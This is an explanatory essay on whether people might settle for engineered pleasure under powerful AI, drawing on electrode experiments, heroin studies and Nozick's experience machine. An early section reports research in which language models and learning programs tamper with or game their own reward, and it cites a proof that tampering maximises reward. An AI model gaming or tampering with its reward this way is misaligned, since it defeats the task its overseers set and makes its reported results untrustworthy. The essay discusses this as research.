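# Human wireheading under powerful AI: the risk that people settle for pleasure when machines run their world

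## What human wireheading is and why powerful AI might bring it about

Human wireheading means obtaining pleasure or reward directly, apart from the activities and achievements that normally produce it. The standard example is a person with an electrode in the brain who presses a button for the reward that food, sex or success would otherwise bring. Many writers use the term more broadly. *Wireheading*, a reference entry on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the rationality forum LessWrong, extends it to any method that maximises a good feeling while failing to realise what people value. Under this definition, cocaine, cigarettes and gambling already count, and simulated worlds, engineered entertainment and artificial companions could too.

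Powerful AI here means AI able to do nearly all economically useful work and to run institutions with little human help. Such AI could supply almost any experience on request and keep the food and electricity coming while people enjoyed those experiences. Some people worry that a large share of humanity would then turn to wireheading, living on manufactured reward and no longer doing the things they themselves care about. No one would have to force them, and the AI would need no hostile aim.

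### The machine sense of the word

AI researchers also use the word "wireheading" for a fault in machines. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) define it as an agent manipulating the process that measures its reward instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. They treat it as a special case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose. Others use the term more loosely. *AIs could become reward junkies* (The Next Web, 2021), an essay by the futures researcher Anders Sandberg and the historian Thomas Moynihan, applies it to an imagined kitchen robot that is rewarded for each measure of cleaning fluid it uses and so pours the fluid down the sink. The robot does not tamper with how its reward is measured, so under the stricter definition this is only reward hacking.

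Africa and Ting trained two small language models to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, each model graded its own answers, and those grades were its reward. On summaries, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was near 0.05. When the reward came from an outside measure, accuracy was about 0.20.

The paper also contains a short proof. Suppose that tampering is possible in every situation and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most r < 1 on average. An agent that tampers at every step gets 1 each time. If it works honestly for one step, it loses at least 1 − r on average, and nothing it does later can make up the loss, however heavily it discounts the future. The agent therefore expects the most reward from tampering at every step.

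People do not maximise a single number, so the proof is not about them, but what protects them at present is that its assumptions do not hold for them. The wire is not available in every situation, and it does not give full reward for long, because someone who stops eating and earning soon loses the means to carry on. Much of the worry about powerful AI is that it would make those assumptions true of people.

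### Where the word and the worry come from

Larry Niven, an American science-fiction writer, coined "wirehead" in his 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy". Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) traces the AI usage to Niven's novels, while Africa and Ting trace it to James Olds and Peter Milner's experiments in the 1950s, in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their brains. The two accounts are compatible, since Niven cites the rat experiments in his stories.

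The worry predates brain electrodes. Sandberg and Moynihan trace it to Victorian Britain, where the satirist Samuel Butler speculated that people were becoming a "sort of parasite" on their own machines. The biologist Ray Lankester's favourite illustration was the parasitic barnacle *Sacculina*, which starts life with a segmented body and a head, then attaches itself to a host and turns into a headless blob that lives off the host's nutrients. "Perhaps we are all drifting," he wrote, "tending to the condition of intellectual barnacles." The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane later repeated the warning. By the 1930s Olaf Stapledon was writing about skullcaps that stimulate the brain's centres directly and bring down a civilisation, and Aldous Huxley had put a whole society on a pleasure drug in *Brave New World*. Isaac Asimov, writing in 1963 with the electrode experiments in mind, feared an "addiction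 to end all addictions".

This history contains two different fears. Butler and Lankester thought that comfort would let human faculties wither, whether or not people felt great pleasure. Stapledon and Asimov thought that intense pleasure would crowd out everything else. Powerful AI revives both fears, because the same technology would do the work and supply the pleasure.

Sandberg and Moynihan write that the more persistently a fear recurs, the more reason there is to suspect that it is a preconception rather than a finding. They think human wireheading is almost certainly not among the most pressing risks. History offers some evidence against the earlier predictions, since a century and a half of rising comfort has not made people as passive as barnacles. But it is weaker evidence against a forecast about what will happen once machines do nearly all the work, because they don't yet.

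### How reward and benefit come apart

Wireheading is possible because animals pursue signals that used to accompany survival and reproduction, rather than survival and reproduction themselves. In an essay on why organisms mostly do not fake their own rewards, Tomasik (2014) points out that simple creatures do not know how to do it on purpose. They may still do it by accident, by stumbling on a drug. If the drug is common enough, natural selection eventually favours individuals that find it less rewarding. That protection takes many generations to evolve, so it is too slow to guard against products that a manufacturer can change in a week.

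The brain also produces the pull towards a reward ("wanting") and the pleasure of getting it ("liking") through different circuits, according to evidence reviewed in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018), some of it from Berridge's own group at the University of Michigan. Wanting depends on a large, robust system that uses dopamine. Liking depends on a few small "hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat and, by extrapolation, about a cubic centimetre in a person. Injecting opioids or certain related chemicals into a hotspot can double or triple a rat's signs of pleasure, which dopamine never does. The same injections just outside a hotspot increase wanting but not liking, which sometimes falls.

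People also show this split between wanting and liking. Under some conditions, cocaine addicts will work for infusions too weak for them to feel, and Berridge thinks the famous brain electrodes may have caused a lot of wanting but not much pleasure. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a review from July 2026, applies the distinction to rich food, where the drive to eat can rise without a matching rise in enjoyment. If this is right, "settling for pleasure" is too generous a description of some cases, because a product could keep someone using it for hours by making them want it, even if they don't enjoy it.

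The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen used the term "supernormal stimuli" for artificial stimuli that trigger an evolved response more strongly than natural ones do. When he gave birds a choice between real eggs and fakes that were bigger and spottier, the birds preferred the fakes and neglected their own offspring.

In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, applied the idea to consumer goods. His example was the candy bar, which has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food hunter-gatherers ate, so it matches the tastes people inherited from them better than real food ever did. Sellers have a strong incentive to improve the taste but a weaker one to improve the nourishment, because buyers cannot taste healthfulness. He also argued that the need for paying subscribers may not stop video game makers from producing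 games so addictive that players lose their jobs, because makers compete and a game 5% more addictive might take 50% of a rival's customers.

Those percentages are only illustrative, and he conceded that players who die at the keyboard were the exception in 2007. He also relied on the view that willpower draws on a limited supply of mental energy, which psychologists have since disputed, but his argument about incentives doesn't depend on it. The one limit he considered was the customer's need to stay employed, and that limit disappears if people's income no longer depends on their work.

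Hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people's feelings to drift back towards their usual level after a change for better or worse, works against all this. A pay rise, for example, pleases people for some months and then feels normal. Tomasik gives an evolutionary reason for such limits, which is that a creature without boredom or diminishing returns might exploit a single source of reward until it died of exhaustion or thirst. Any unchanging pleasure should therefore lose its appeal. But a supplier that keeps varying the stimulus may prevent boredom, and people may keep pursuing things they no longer enjoy.

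An experiment on machines also gives some reason for caution about relying on satiation as a safeguard. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested learning programs with bounded, "homeostatic" rewards, which depend on keeping some internal quantity at a healthy level. The programs solved a puzzle with a locked door in 71 of 80 runs when they could not tamper with the reward, but in only 2 of 80 when they had an extra action that let them do so. On a harder puzzle, the researchers expected 6 successes in 20 and got none. Small programs in a grid world are weak evidence about people, but limiting the reward did not make these programs return to their task.

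Wireheading is a mistake when people defeat their own considered aims by satisfying the signals that stand for those aims. For example, someone who hopes for close friends might spend every evening with a program that produces the feeling of having them, and still have no close friends. A considered aim is what a person would want after informed reflection, which can differ from what they choose in the moment. One reason for the difference is Berridge's "wanting", which ordinarily lends urgency to goals that people endorse but pulls against those goals in addiction.

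Tomasik's discussion of self-modifying machines shows how this can happen without any error in reasoning. An agent that could rewrite itself to register permanent success would refuse if it judged the change by its current values, because it foresees that its current goals would go unmet, but it would accept if it judged by the values it would have afterwards, because it would then have no complaint. A contented wirehead who reports that all is well is judging by the values they have after the change, and the dispute is over how much weight that judgement deserves.

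Considered preference is still a difficult standard to apply, because nobody can observe it directly and different ways of idealising a person's wishes give different results. Tomasik notes that one natural way to extend evolved motives would be to make people better at copying their genes, a goal he does not hold at all. Critics who say what people would want on reflection may also be describing what they themselves want.

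### Three routes into the state

People might choose wireheading knowingly, as they would if they plugged into the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experiences they choose while they float in a tank. They might drift into it through many small choices, without ever deciding to give up on the world. Or an AI might impose it on them. The first two cases are the subject here, and they call for different objections because an informed adult's decision has a claim to respect that a slow slide into habit may lack.

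Imposed wireheading is a problem of AI design. GreaterWrong warns that a general AI naively programmed to increase human happiness might wirehead people without their consent, since that is easier than giving them what they value. In Herbert W. Franke's 1963 novel *The Orchid Cage*, machines built to maximise happiness reduce people to disembodied pleasure centres. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) discusses a related fault, which he calls corrupting the reward generator and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "perverse instantiation", and proposes mathematical designs to avoid it. Specifying the AI's goal better could in principle solve this problem, but not that of people who ask for the pleasure themselves. Hibbard closes his book with the separate hope that humanity will use superintelligent AI for scientific discovery and avoid a "hedonistic dead end".

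### The argument in five claims

The full worry needs all five of the following claims, and each can fail on its own.

1. People can get reward apart from what reward evolved to track. Drugs and candy bars make this the best supported of the five. To refute it in the form that matters, someone would have to show that direct reward undoes itself: that people tire of it and return to ordinary life without any outside push. If the reward turned out to be mostly craving, few people would have a reason to choose it knowingly, but they could still drift into it.

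2. Capable AI makes such reward cheaper, stronger and more personal. The claim is about a difference, so the popularity of AI products does not establish it. The right comparison is with entertainment and company that owe nothing to AI. The claim fails if AI-made versions hold people no more tightly than the older kinds do, or if human appetite has a ceiling that existing products already reach.

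3. AI that does the work removes the penalties that now pull people back. At present a person who neglects everything for a game runs out of money, and usually hears about it from an employer first. Those checks would weaken in what Bostrom calls a solved world, where technology meets every practical need and human effort is unnecessary. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add two related dangers: enfeeblement, as people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, and a loss of purpose among people who are safe and comfortable. The evidence against this claim would be people who no longer need to work and who keep up demanding projects and close relationships anyway. Their conduct would suggest that the penalties were never what held them.

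4. Neither individuals nor institutions will stop the drift. Yudkowsky argued that self-control evolved for weaker temptations and that regulators attend to spectacular failures, not to slow, low-grade harm. One reader replied beneath the essay that economists' models keep reaching a milder conclusion: give people a means of self-control and that is enough, unless they underestimate their own weakness. Another had never bought *World of Warcraft*, for fear of liking it too much. The claim fails if people in large numbers foresee the problem and adopt commitment devices, arrangements by which they limit their own later choices, or if laws reduce compulsive use without driving it elsewhere.

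5. The result is a grave and lasting loss. GreaterWrong grants that a civilisation of wireheads tended by robots would be a state of maximum happiness, and objects that it would have no art, love or scientific discovery. Anyone who holds that happiness is the only good will deny that the loss is grave, and no experiment can settle that disagreement. Sandberg and Moynihan hold a less extreme view, that some forms of wireheading, done well, could open up new kinds of joy and meaning. Whether the loss would last is a more factual matter. Grey and Segerie reserve the term existential risk for threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential. A society that could change its mind after a generation would not meet that test, however badly it had spent the time.

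In 2015 Hibbard asked his readers to imagine a constant electronic companion that would answer questions, order food, play chess and chat. By October 2026 conversational assistants can do these things, and AI systems also write software, carry out long computer tasks with limited supervision, and make pictures, music and video on request. People can therefore already buy AI-made reward, and researchers can study it, though it falls far short of any experience on demand. Powerful AI in the sense used here does not exist. People still do most of the world's work, and most of them lose their income if they stop. For now, evidence about life without that penalty has to come from people who escaped it by other means, such as a lottery win.

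## Brain electrodes and heroin: reward taken directly

James Olds and Peter Milner found at McGill University in Montreal in 1953 that rats would work just to receive an electric current in the brain. Heroin produces reward chemically, by a similarly short route. Of everything people have tried, electrodes and opioids come closest to the wire of the science-fiction stories. They are therefore the hardest test of the claims that reward can be separated from what it evolved to track, and that neither people nor institutions will stop the drift towards such reward.

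### What the rats did

Olds and Milner made their discovery by accident. They meant to put an electrode in an area of a rat's midbrain involved in sleep, but Olds was new to surgery, and the tip ended up far forward of its target. Olds switched the current on by hand when the rat stood in a particular spot, and he noticed that it kept going back there. When he changed the spot, the rat's preference changed too. Each shock lasted a quarter of a second, according to a memoir of Olds from the National Academy of Sciences (2024). Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, calls the discovery a convergence of "ineptitude and insight". Physiologists had stimulated the same regions in cats for years without seeing this effect. Norgren thinks they missed it because, unlike Olds, they had no training in the psychology of learning.

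In the paper that made them famous, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner let the rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the procedure. For three hours each press sent current to the electrode, and for another half hour it did nothing. The experimenters divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted how many contained at least one press. If a rat pressed more often while the current was on, they took the site to be rewarding. The strongest effects came from the septal area, in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus. Other sites made no difference, and a few made the rats avoid the lever.

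The first rat to use the lever pressed about once every five seconds, or roughly 700 times an hour, as Olds recalled in a 1956 magazine article reproduced on HedWeb's *James Olds*. The rates of thousands an hour often given in popular accounts came from later work at other brain sites, reported in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958). Rats pressed up to 7,000 times an hour with the electrode tip in one part of the midbrain and often around 5,000 in the rear of the hypothalamus, but only about 200 at the front of the forebrain. Without any current, a rat that had got used to the box pressed five times an hour or less.

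Rewarding sites were common. Olds and his colleagues placed 76 electrodes to try to sample the midbrain and forebrain at random, and rats sought the current at 36 of them and avoided it at 11. Olds was cautious about using press rates to measure how much a rat wanted the current, because he thought the rate probably depended on how many reward cells lay around the electrode's tip. A slow rate might mean only that the electrode had reached a thin strip of them.

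An animal shut in a small box might just be repeating a movement, so he also tested whether the rats were seeking the current. He made hungry rats run a maze with the current at the far end. Their first run of the day averaged over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. On those later days they had received no current since the day before, so they were running towards something they remembered. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave them increasingly painful shocks to the feet to reach a second lever. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured to eat.

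Whether the rats ever had enough depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area, which pressed 1,000 times when it had an hour a day, pressed only 1,000 times in total when Olds gave it the full 24 hours. Olds called this genuine satiation. Wireheading would be much less worrying if direct reward always led to satiation, but anyone building a device for sale could choose a site where it doesn't.

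### Did the rats starve?

In the best-known retelling, rats press the lever until they starve to death. Something like this has happened in the laboratory, but under conditions the retelling omits.

Olds's 1956 article describes a milder result. After 24 hours without food, a rat entered a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms and electrical brain stimulation halfway along the right one. It learned to turn right, stopped halfway every time and never went on to the food. The test was short, however, and the rat did not starve.

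The stronger claim rests on experiments such as Routtenberg and Lindy's *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965). Rats could press for food or for stimulation only during a limited period each day, so a rat that spent the whole period on stimulation went without food until the next day. Some gave up food to the point of starvation. When Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer set no time limit in a 1964 experiment, their rats pressed a great deal but also ate and slept. Rats can therefore fit in both food and stimulation unless a time limit makes them choose.

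When Olds turned off the current, his first lever-pressing rat tried the lever about seven more times and went to sleep. If he then gave it a single free shock, which he called an hors d'oeuvre, it started pressing again. The rat's interest seems to have depended partly on having just received a shock, much as someone who is not hungry may eat one peanut and then finish the bowl. People addicted to heroin do not usually lose interest so easily, and many go on craving it for years.

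### Robert Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes into people's brains in the 1950s. Most of them were patients with severe mental illness or epilepsy, and he hoped to treat them. He also gave some of them a button that let them stimulate their own brains.

In his book *Physical Control of the Mind*, the physiologist José Delgado describes a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleep, who carried a small stimulator with several buttons and a counter for 17 weeks. The man most often pressed the button for a point in the septal region, which made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm. He never reached it, and he often felt impatient and anxious. The button also relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a reason to press it besides pleasure. Heath's own 1963 report on two patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation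 of the Brain in Man*, similarly concludes that people would stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One of the two kept stimulating a site that, by Heath's account, brought him close to a memory he could not quite recover, and it irritated him.

The most famous patient is B-19, a 24-year-old gay man who had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reports that stimulation gave him pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation. He protested whenever the researchers took the stimulation unit away and pleaded to use it a few more times. They then used the stimulation to try to make him heterosexual. The attempt involved pornography and time with a prostitute, according to proto.life's *The shocking thing about the brain*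 (2018).

The ethical objections to this work go well beyond B-19. Heath also gave LSD and bulbocapnine, a drug that interested brainwashing researchers, to Black prisoners who did not know what they were taking, allegedly for the CIA. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) examines an experiment that Heath's group published in 1963. The group placed electrodes in eight structures of a 35-year-old man's brain, gave him a lever and a button, and kept changing which electrode each one controlled. They did not report that he had consented or understood the purpose, and they described him as "clearly nonnormal". Koivuniemi and Otto count this as mind control, which they define as deliberately changing someone's behaviour by direct brain stimulation without their consent.

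Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, found that nearly all professional and popular accounts of Heath's work praised it for almost twenty years, and that sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s. Heath's biographer, Lone Frank, argues in History News Network's interview *Was a Tulane Psychiatrist Described by Some as a Monster a Victim* that people now judge him by later standards. Some who watched his films of the sessions found him sinister, while two writers quoted in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* thought him "compassionate" and almost courtly with patients.

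The ethical problems also weaken the reports as evidence. The patients were ill and depended on Heath, who questioned them and had a theory that the septal area produced pleasure. He also wanted B-19's treatment to work, and it relied on the euphoria B-19 reported. The patients may have felt pleasure, but a handful of reports gathered this way cannot establish that the stimulation is blissful.

### A woman who could not leave the dial alone

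A better-documented case came from a pain clinic. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a brain region that relays sensory signals. She could control the current at home. The stimulation produced erotic sensations, and she came to use it compulsively, at worst for whole days. She neglected her family, stopped washing, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial.

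While the current was on, her left side became weak and lost feeling. Her verbal abilities got worse, though her spatial abilities improved, and her level of the stress hormone cortisol rose. The researchers concluded that the case establishes "the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation".

She also tried to stop. At times she asked her family to limit her access to the device, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. This commitment device failed because the people holding the stimulator gave it back when she asked. In later years, her use was accompanied by attacks of anxiety and long periods of near-total inactivity. It would be hard to say she had settled for pleasure, since her requests for limits suggest that, on reflection, she wanted less of it.

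### Wanting without pleasure

Kent Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking helps explain much of this. The anxious man with narcolepsy and the woman with the sore finger both acted as though the current mattered enormously, but neither seems to have found it satisfying. The distinction came from animal experiments, so the evidence for it doesn't rest only on a few unusual patients.

Researchers judge a rat's pleasure by watching its face. Rats, monkeys and human babies make similar expressions in response to taste, such as licking their lips at something sweet and gaping at something bitter. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) uses these expressions to map sites where drugs increase liking. Berridge and Valenstein used the same test with electrodes in 1991. They stimulated the hypothalamus at places where the current made rats eat, and then put sugar solution in their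 mouths. If the current worked by making food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more. They did not, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust. The current therefore made them eat without making them enjoy the food.

Removing dopamine gave the reverse result. In experiments that Berridge and his colleagues began in the late 1980s, rats that had lost nearly all their brain dopamine would not seek food and had to be fed by tube, but they still licked their lips at sugar. More recently, his group paired stimulation of the amygdala with a rod that shocked rats when they touched it. Some of them went back to the rod repeatedly, although it hurt them each time.

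Studies of people, who can rate their own feelings, support this. Berridge reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that produces surges of dopamine, does not raise ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. When people take amphetamine, the size of the dopamine surge in the nucleus accumbens, a centre of the reward system, corresponds to how much they want more of the drug but only poorly to how much they like it.

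Still, Berridge's reading of the electrode cases is a reinterpretation made decades later, and some of the evidence contradicts it. Moan and Heath did report euphoria in B-19. Delgado and two colleagues stimulated the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, in a reserved man with epilepsy, and within half a minute he was talking more than twice as much, joking and singing loudly. This lasted about ten minutes and happened in three sessions. In 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs found that stimulation could make cats purr at only three of more than 400 sites, all in the part of the hypothalamus where Olds found twenty years later that rats worked hardest for stimulation. Purring is weak evidence of pleasure, because cats also purr when they are hurt, but the caudate patient's behavior is hard to explain as pure craving.

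On this evidence, electrodes can reliably produce compulsion but only sometimes pleasure. This makes deliberately choosing the wire less attractive than science fiction suggests. It also makes drifting into its use more worrying, since a person can keep returning for years to a device they do not much enjoy. This limit on pleasure may be temporary, because the old electrodes were crude and the hotspots for liking are small. A wire or drug aimed precisely at those hotspots might deliver the pleasure that Heath's patients mostly did not feel, and powerful AI could speed up the research needed to develop one.

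### What modern implants show

Doctors now use deep brain stimulation, in which a pacemaker-like device sends current through electrodes in the brain, to treat Parkinson's disease, tremor and some psychiatric illnesses. *The Clinical and Ethical Practice of Neuromodulation* (Christen and Müller, 2017) reports that more than 130,000 people had received it over thirty years. If electrodes anywhere in the brain affected people as they did Portenoy's patient, cases like hers would be common and well known, and they aren't. But most of these people have electrodes aimed at circuits for movement, so the lack of such cases is only weak evidence about what an implant built for pleasure would do.

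Electrodes near the reward system can change what people want, sometimes for the better. Koivuniemi and Otto discuss a man who received stimulation of the nucleus accumbens for anxiety. His anxiety did not improve, but his alcohol dependence went into remission. A woman treated for depression kept having relapses, but her anorexia disappeared. However, *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* notes that some people with Parkinson's disease have started binge eating after stimulation of another site, the subthalamic nucleus. The doctors intended none of these changes. Stimulation can evidently weaken a craving as well as strengthen one, but nobody could predict which it would do.

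A few patients have asked for stronger stimulation than their illness required. A 2012 paper by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, describes one, a man with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He became happier as the clinicians raised the voltage. At the highest setting they tried, he found the happiness overwhelming and worried that it was too much. He still asked to go home on a setting a little above the one that controlled his symptoms, because he wanted to feel a bit happier. The clinician refused, and the patient accepted the decision.

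He asked for a modest improvement in mood, not the maximum, and he did not plead as B-19 had. Many people hope for the same improvement from a holiday. His doctor stopped him, because the doctor controlled the settings and saw the device as a treatment. Clinics usually let patients adjust the current only within limits, if at all. Here an institution prevented a drift toward stimulation for pleasure, but this safeguard works because the device needs a surgeon to implant it and a specialist to program it. It would offer no protection against the cheap home stimulators that Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who study catastrophic risks, have forecast.

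### Soldiers who gave up heroin

Unlike brain electrodes, opioids don't require surgery, and millions of people have tried them. The most surprising evidence about them comes from the Vietnam War, when soldiers could buy cheap heroin that was pure enough to smoke.

Lee Robins, a sociologist at Washington University in St Louis, led a government-funded study of Army enlisted men who came home from Vietnam in September 1971. Her team interviewed about 900 of them the following year, checked their accounts against military records and asked for urine samples. Nearly half of the general sample had tried a narcotic in Vietnam, and about a fifth said they had been addicted there. Of the men who had been addicted, only about one in eight became addicted again in the three years after they came home. American experts at the time regarded heroin addiction as close to permanent, and the government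 had expected a wave of addicts that did not come.

About half of the men who had been addicted used heroin again after they came home, and most of those did not return to addiction, so lack of access to the drug does not fully explain their recovery. Few had any treatment, but nearly everything else in their lives had changed. They had left the war, their units and the places where they used to smoke, and gone back to families and jobs. In the United States heroin was also more expensive and much less pure, and using it usually meant a needle and a risk of arrest.

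The study is good evidence that most people do not stay hooked on strong direct reward. It is weaker evidence about life under powerful AI, because the soldiers came home to the need to earn a living and pay for the drug, pressures that such AI might remove. Robins's design cannot separate the effect of the soldiers being back among people they cared about from the effect of the drug's higher price.

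### Rats with something else to do

Animal experiments can separate them better, and in the last two decades several have given rats a real choice. In most earlier addiction studies, a rat sat in a bare cage with nothing of interest except a lever that delivered a drug.

Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues at the University of Bordeaux offered rats two levers in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007). One injected cocaine into a vein, and the other gave water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Ninety-four percent of the rats preferred the saccharin. Most still chose it when the researchers raised the dose of cocaine, and rats with a long history of heavy cocaine use generally switched to saccharin too. In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse let rats choose between a drug, either methamphetamine or heroin, and a minute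 with another rat. Nearly all chose the other rat, including those that met the researchers' criteria for addiction.

These results are weaker evidence than they first seem against the idea that direct reward crowds out everything else. Saccharin is itself a supernormal stimulus, sweetness without the food it used to signal, so the Bordeaux rats were choosing between two kinds of wireheading. In Venniro's experiment, the preference for company weakened when the researchers delayed the door's opening or added a foot shock. Many of the things people care about most, such as a friendship or a skill, come only after a long delay and some pain. Heroin also had a stronger hold on rats than cocaine in later work by Ahmed's group, where long daily access led many more of them to choose the drug over the sweet drink.

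The most popular experiment on this subject is much older, and its findings are less reliable. In the late 1970s, Bruce Alexander and his colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada built "Rat Park", a large enclosure where rats of both sexes lived together with space and things to play with. They offered these rats, and others caged alone, a choice between plain water and sweetened water containing morphine. The caged rats drank far more morphine. Popular books and videos present this as evidence that loneliness causes addiction.

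Attempts to replicate Rat Park do not support so simple a lesson. Bruce Petrie repeated the comparison in the 1990s with rats of the same general type and found that housing did not determine how much morphine they drank. He suggested that the supplier's rats might have changed genetically since the original study. That study also used small groups and had to measure drinking differently in the enclosure and the cages. Other laboratories have since found that richer surroundings reduce drug-taking in some experiments, especially with stimulants, so the general idea is better supported than the original result. The experiments that offered an immediate choice support the idea more firmly than Rat Park does.

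### The overdose crisis

Americans had alternatives too, and hundreds of thousands have died of opioid overdoses since the 1990s. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated about 83,000 such deaths in 2023 and about 55,000 in 2024, out of about 80,000 overdose deaths from all drugs that year. The 2024 opioid figure is close to the number of Americans who died in the Vietnam War.

These deaths don't directly measure how many people chose pleasure over life. Many of those who died first took opioids prescribed for pain, and many people who stay addicted say they take the drug to avoid withdrawal rather than to feel good. The death toll also depends heavily on potency. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid up to 50 times as strong as heroin, has replaced heroin in much of the American supply, and a user who misjudges the dose may stop breathing within minutes. If the same number of people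 were addicted to a weaker drug, far fewer might die.

But the crisis weakens the most reassuring reading of Robins and the rat experiments. A society with families, jobs and plenty of sugar still lost many people to a cheap and powerful reward, including people who badly wanted to stop. Companies promoted prescription opioids for years before regulators and courts restrained them, and when prescriptions became harder to get, illegal suppliers filled the gap with something stronger. This is fairly good evidence that institutions act late. The fall in deaths in 2024 suggests that they can eventually reduce the harm, though researchers disagree about how much of the fall was due to treatment and overdose-reversal drugs and how much to changes in the illegal supply.

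We can't infer from the soldiers or the overdose figures what most people would do with unlimited access. Most people who try opioids do not become addicted, which suggests that a large majority might resist. Addiction in a small minority of a large population would still be a disaster, but the civilisation would not lose interest in art, love or science.

### Drugs that reduce craving

The same science that can produce craving may also be able to reduce it. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates a gut hormone called GLP-1 and was developed to treat diabetes and obesity. Many people taking it said they had lost interest in alcohol as well as food, and researchers began to test whether this was true.

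In a randomised trial published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2025, Christian Hendershot and colleagues gave 48 adults with alcohol use disorder, who were not seeking treatment, a weekly injection of low-dose semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Before and after the treatment, participants could drink as much of their favourite drink as they liked in a laboratory, within safe limits. The semaglutide group drank less in the second session, an effect the researchers rated as medium to large. In daily life, they reported less craving and fewer drinks on the days when they drank. However, they did not drink on fewer days, and their average number of drinks across all days did not fall significantly more than the placebo group's.

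This trial was too small and short to show whether the effect lasts, and an earlier, larger one gives some reason for doubt. Mette Kruse Klausen and colleagues in Copenhagen gave 127 patients either a placebo or exenatide, an older drug of the same family, for 26 weeks. In 2022 they reported no significant difference in heavy drinking days overall. Drinking did fall more on exenatide among patients with obesity, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the leanest patients seemed to do worse on the drug than on the placebo.

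If drugs of this kind prove effective, they would count against the claim that people cannot stop the drift. A weekly injection is a useful commitment device because the person decides once, when the craving may be weak, rather than every evening. Portenoy's patient could have benefited from something like it. But such a drug cannot make people want to take it. The participants in these trials had a disorder that they or a doctor could name, whereas someone who spends ten contented hours a day with an engineered reward may see nothing to treat.

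## The experience machine: what people say they would choose

Philosophers have asked people to imagine choosing between ordinary life and a lifetime of pleasure since 1974, when Robert Nozick published his thought experiment about the experience machine. Neither Heath's patients nor the soldiers who smoked heroin in Vietnam made that choice. Several philosophers have surveyed people's answers since 2010. Most people refuse the machine as Nozick described it, but the share who accept has ranged from about one in six to more than two in three, depending on the description.

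### Nozick's argument

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who can make people think and feel that they are writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Customers choose their next two years of experiences from a large library. Once inside, they believe the experiences are real, and every two years they come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose again. Nobody needs to stay out to look after others, because the others can plug in too. Nozick told readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in, but powerful AI could do this work.

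Nozick expected readers to refuse, and he gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thought there would be no fact about whether someone long in the tank was brave or kind. He called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine would confine people to a world made by other people, with no contact with any deeper reality. He then imagined further machines to fill these gaps, including one that turns people into whoever they would like to be and one that produces in the world whatever results they would have produced themselves. He was most disturbed that all the machines would live people's lives for them.

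Nozick was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. If hedonism were true, people would have no self-interested reason to refuse a machine that gave them better experiences. In Weijers and Nicholls's (2018) account of the argument, the next two steps are that the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality, even when they are supposed to ignore their responsibilities to others, and that the best explanation is that reality matters to them in itself.

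Surveys can test both steps, though they cannot settle the debate over hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* notes that although most people value wealth, it doesn't follow that those who don't are mistaken. But a forecast about wireheading depends on what people want and whether they will act on it, whether or not hedonism is true.

### Offering people the machine

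Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, surveyed students about the experience machine, which Nozick had not done. In August 2012 he handed out survey sheets in four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven scenarios, made a choice and gave a reason. His paper *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) reports that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's original scenario, or 84 percent, preferred reality.

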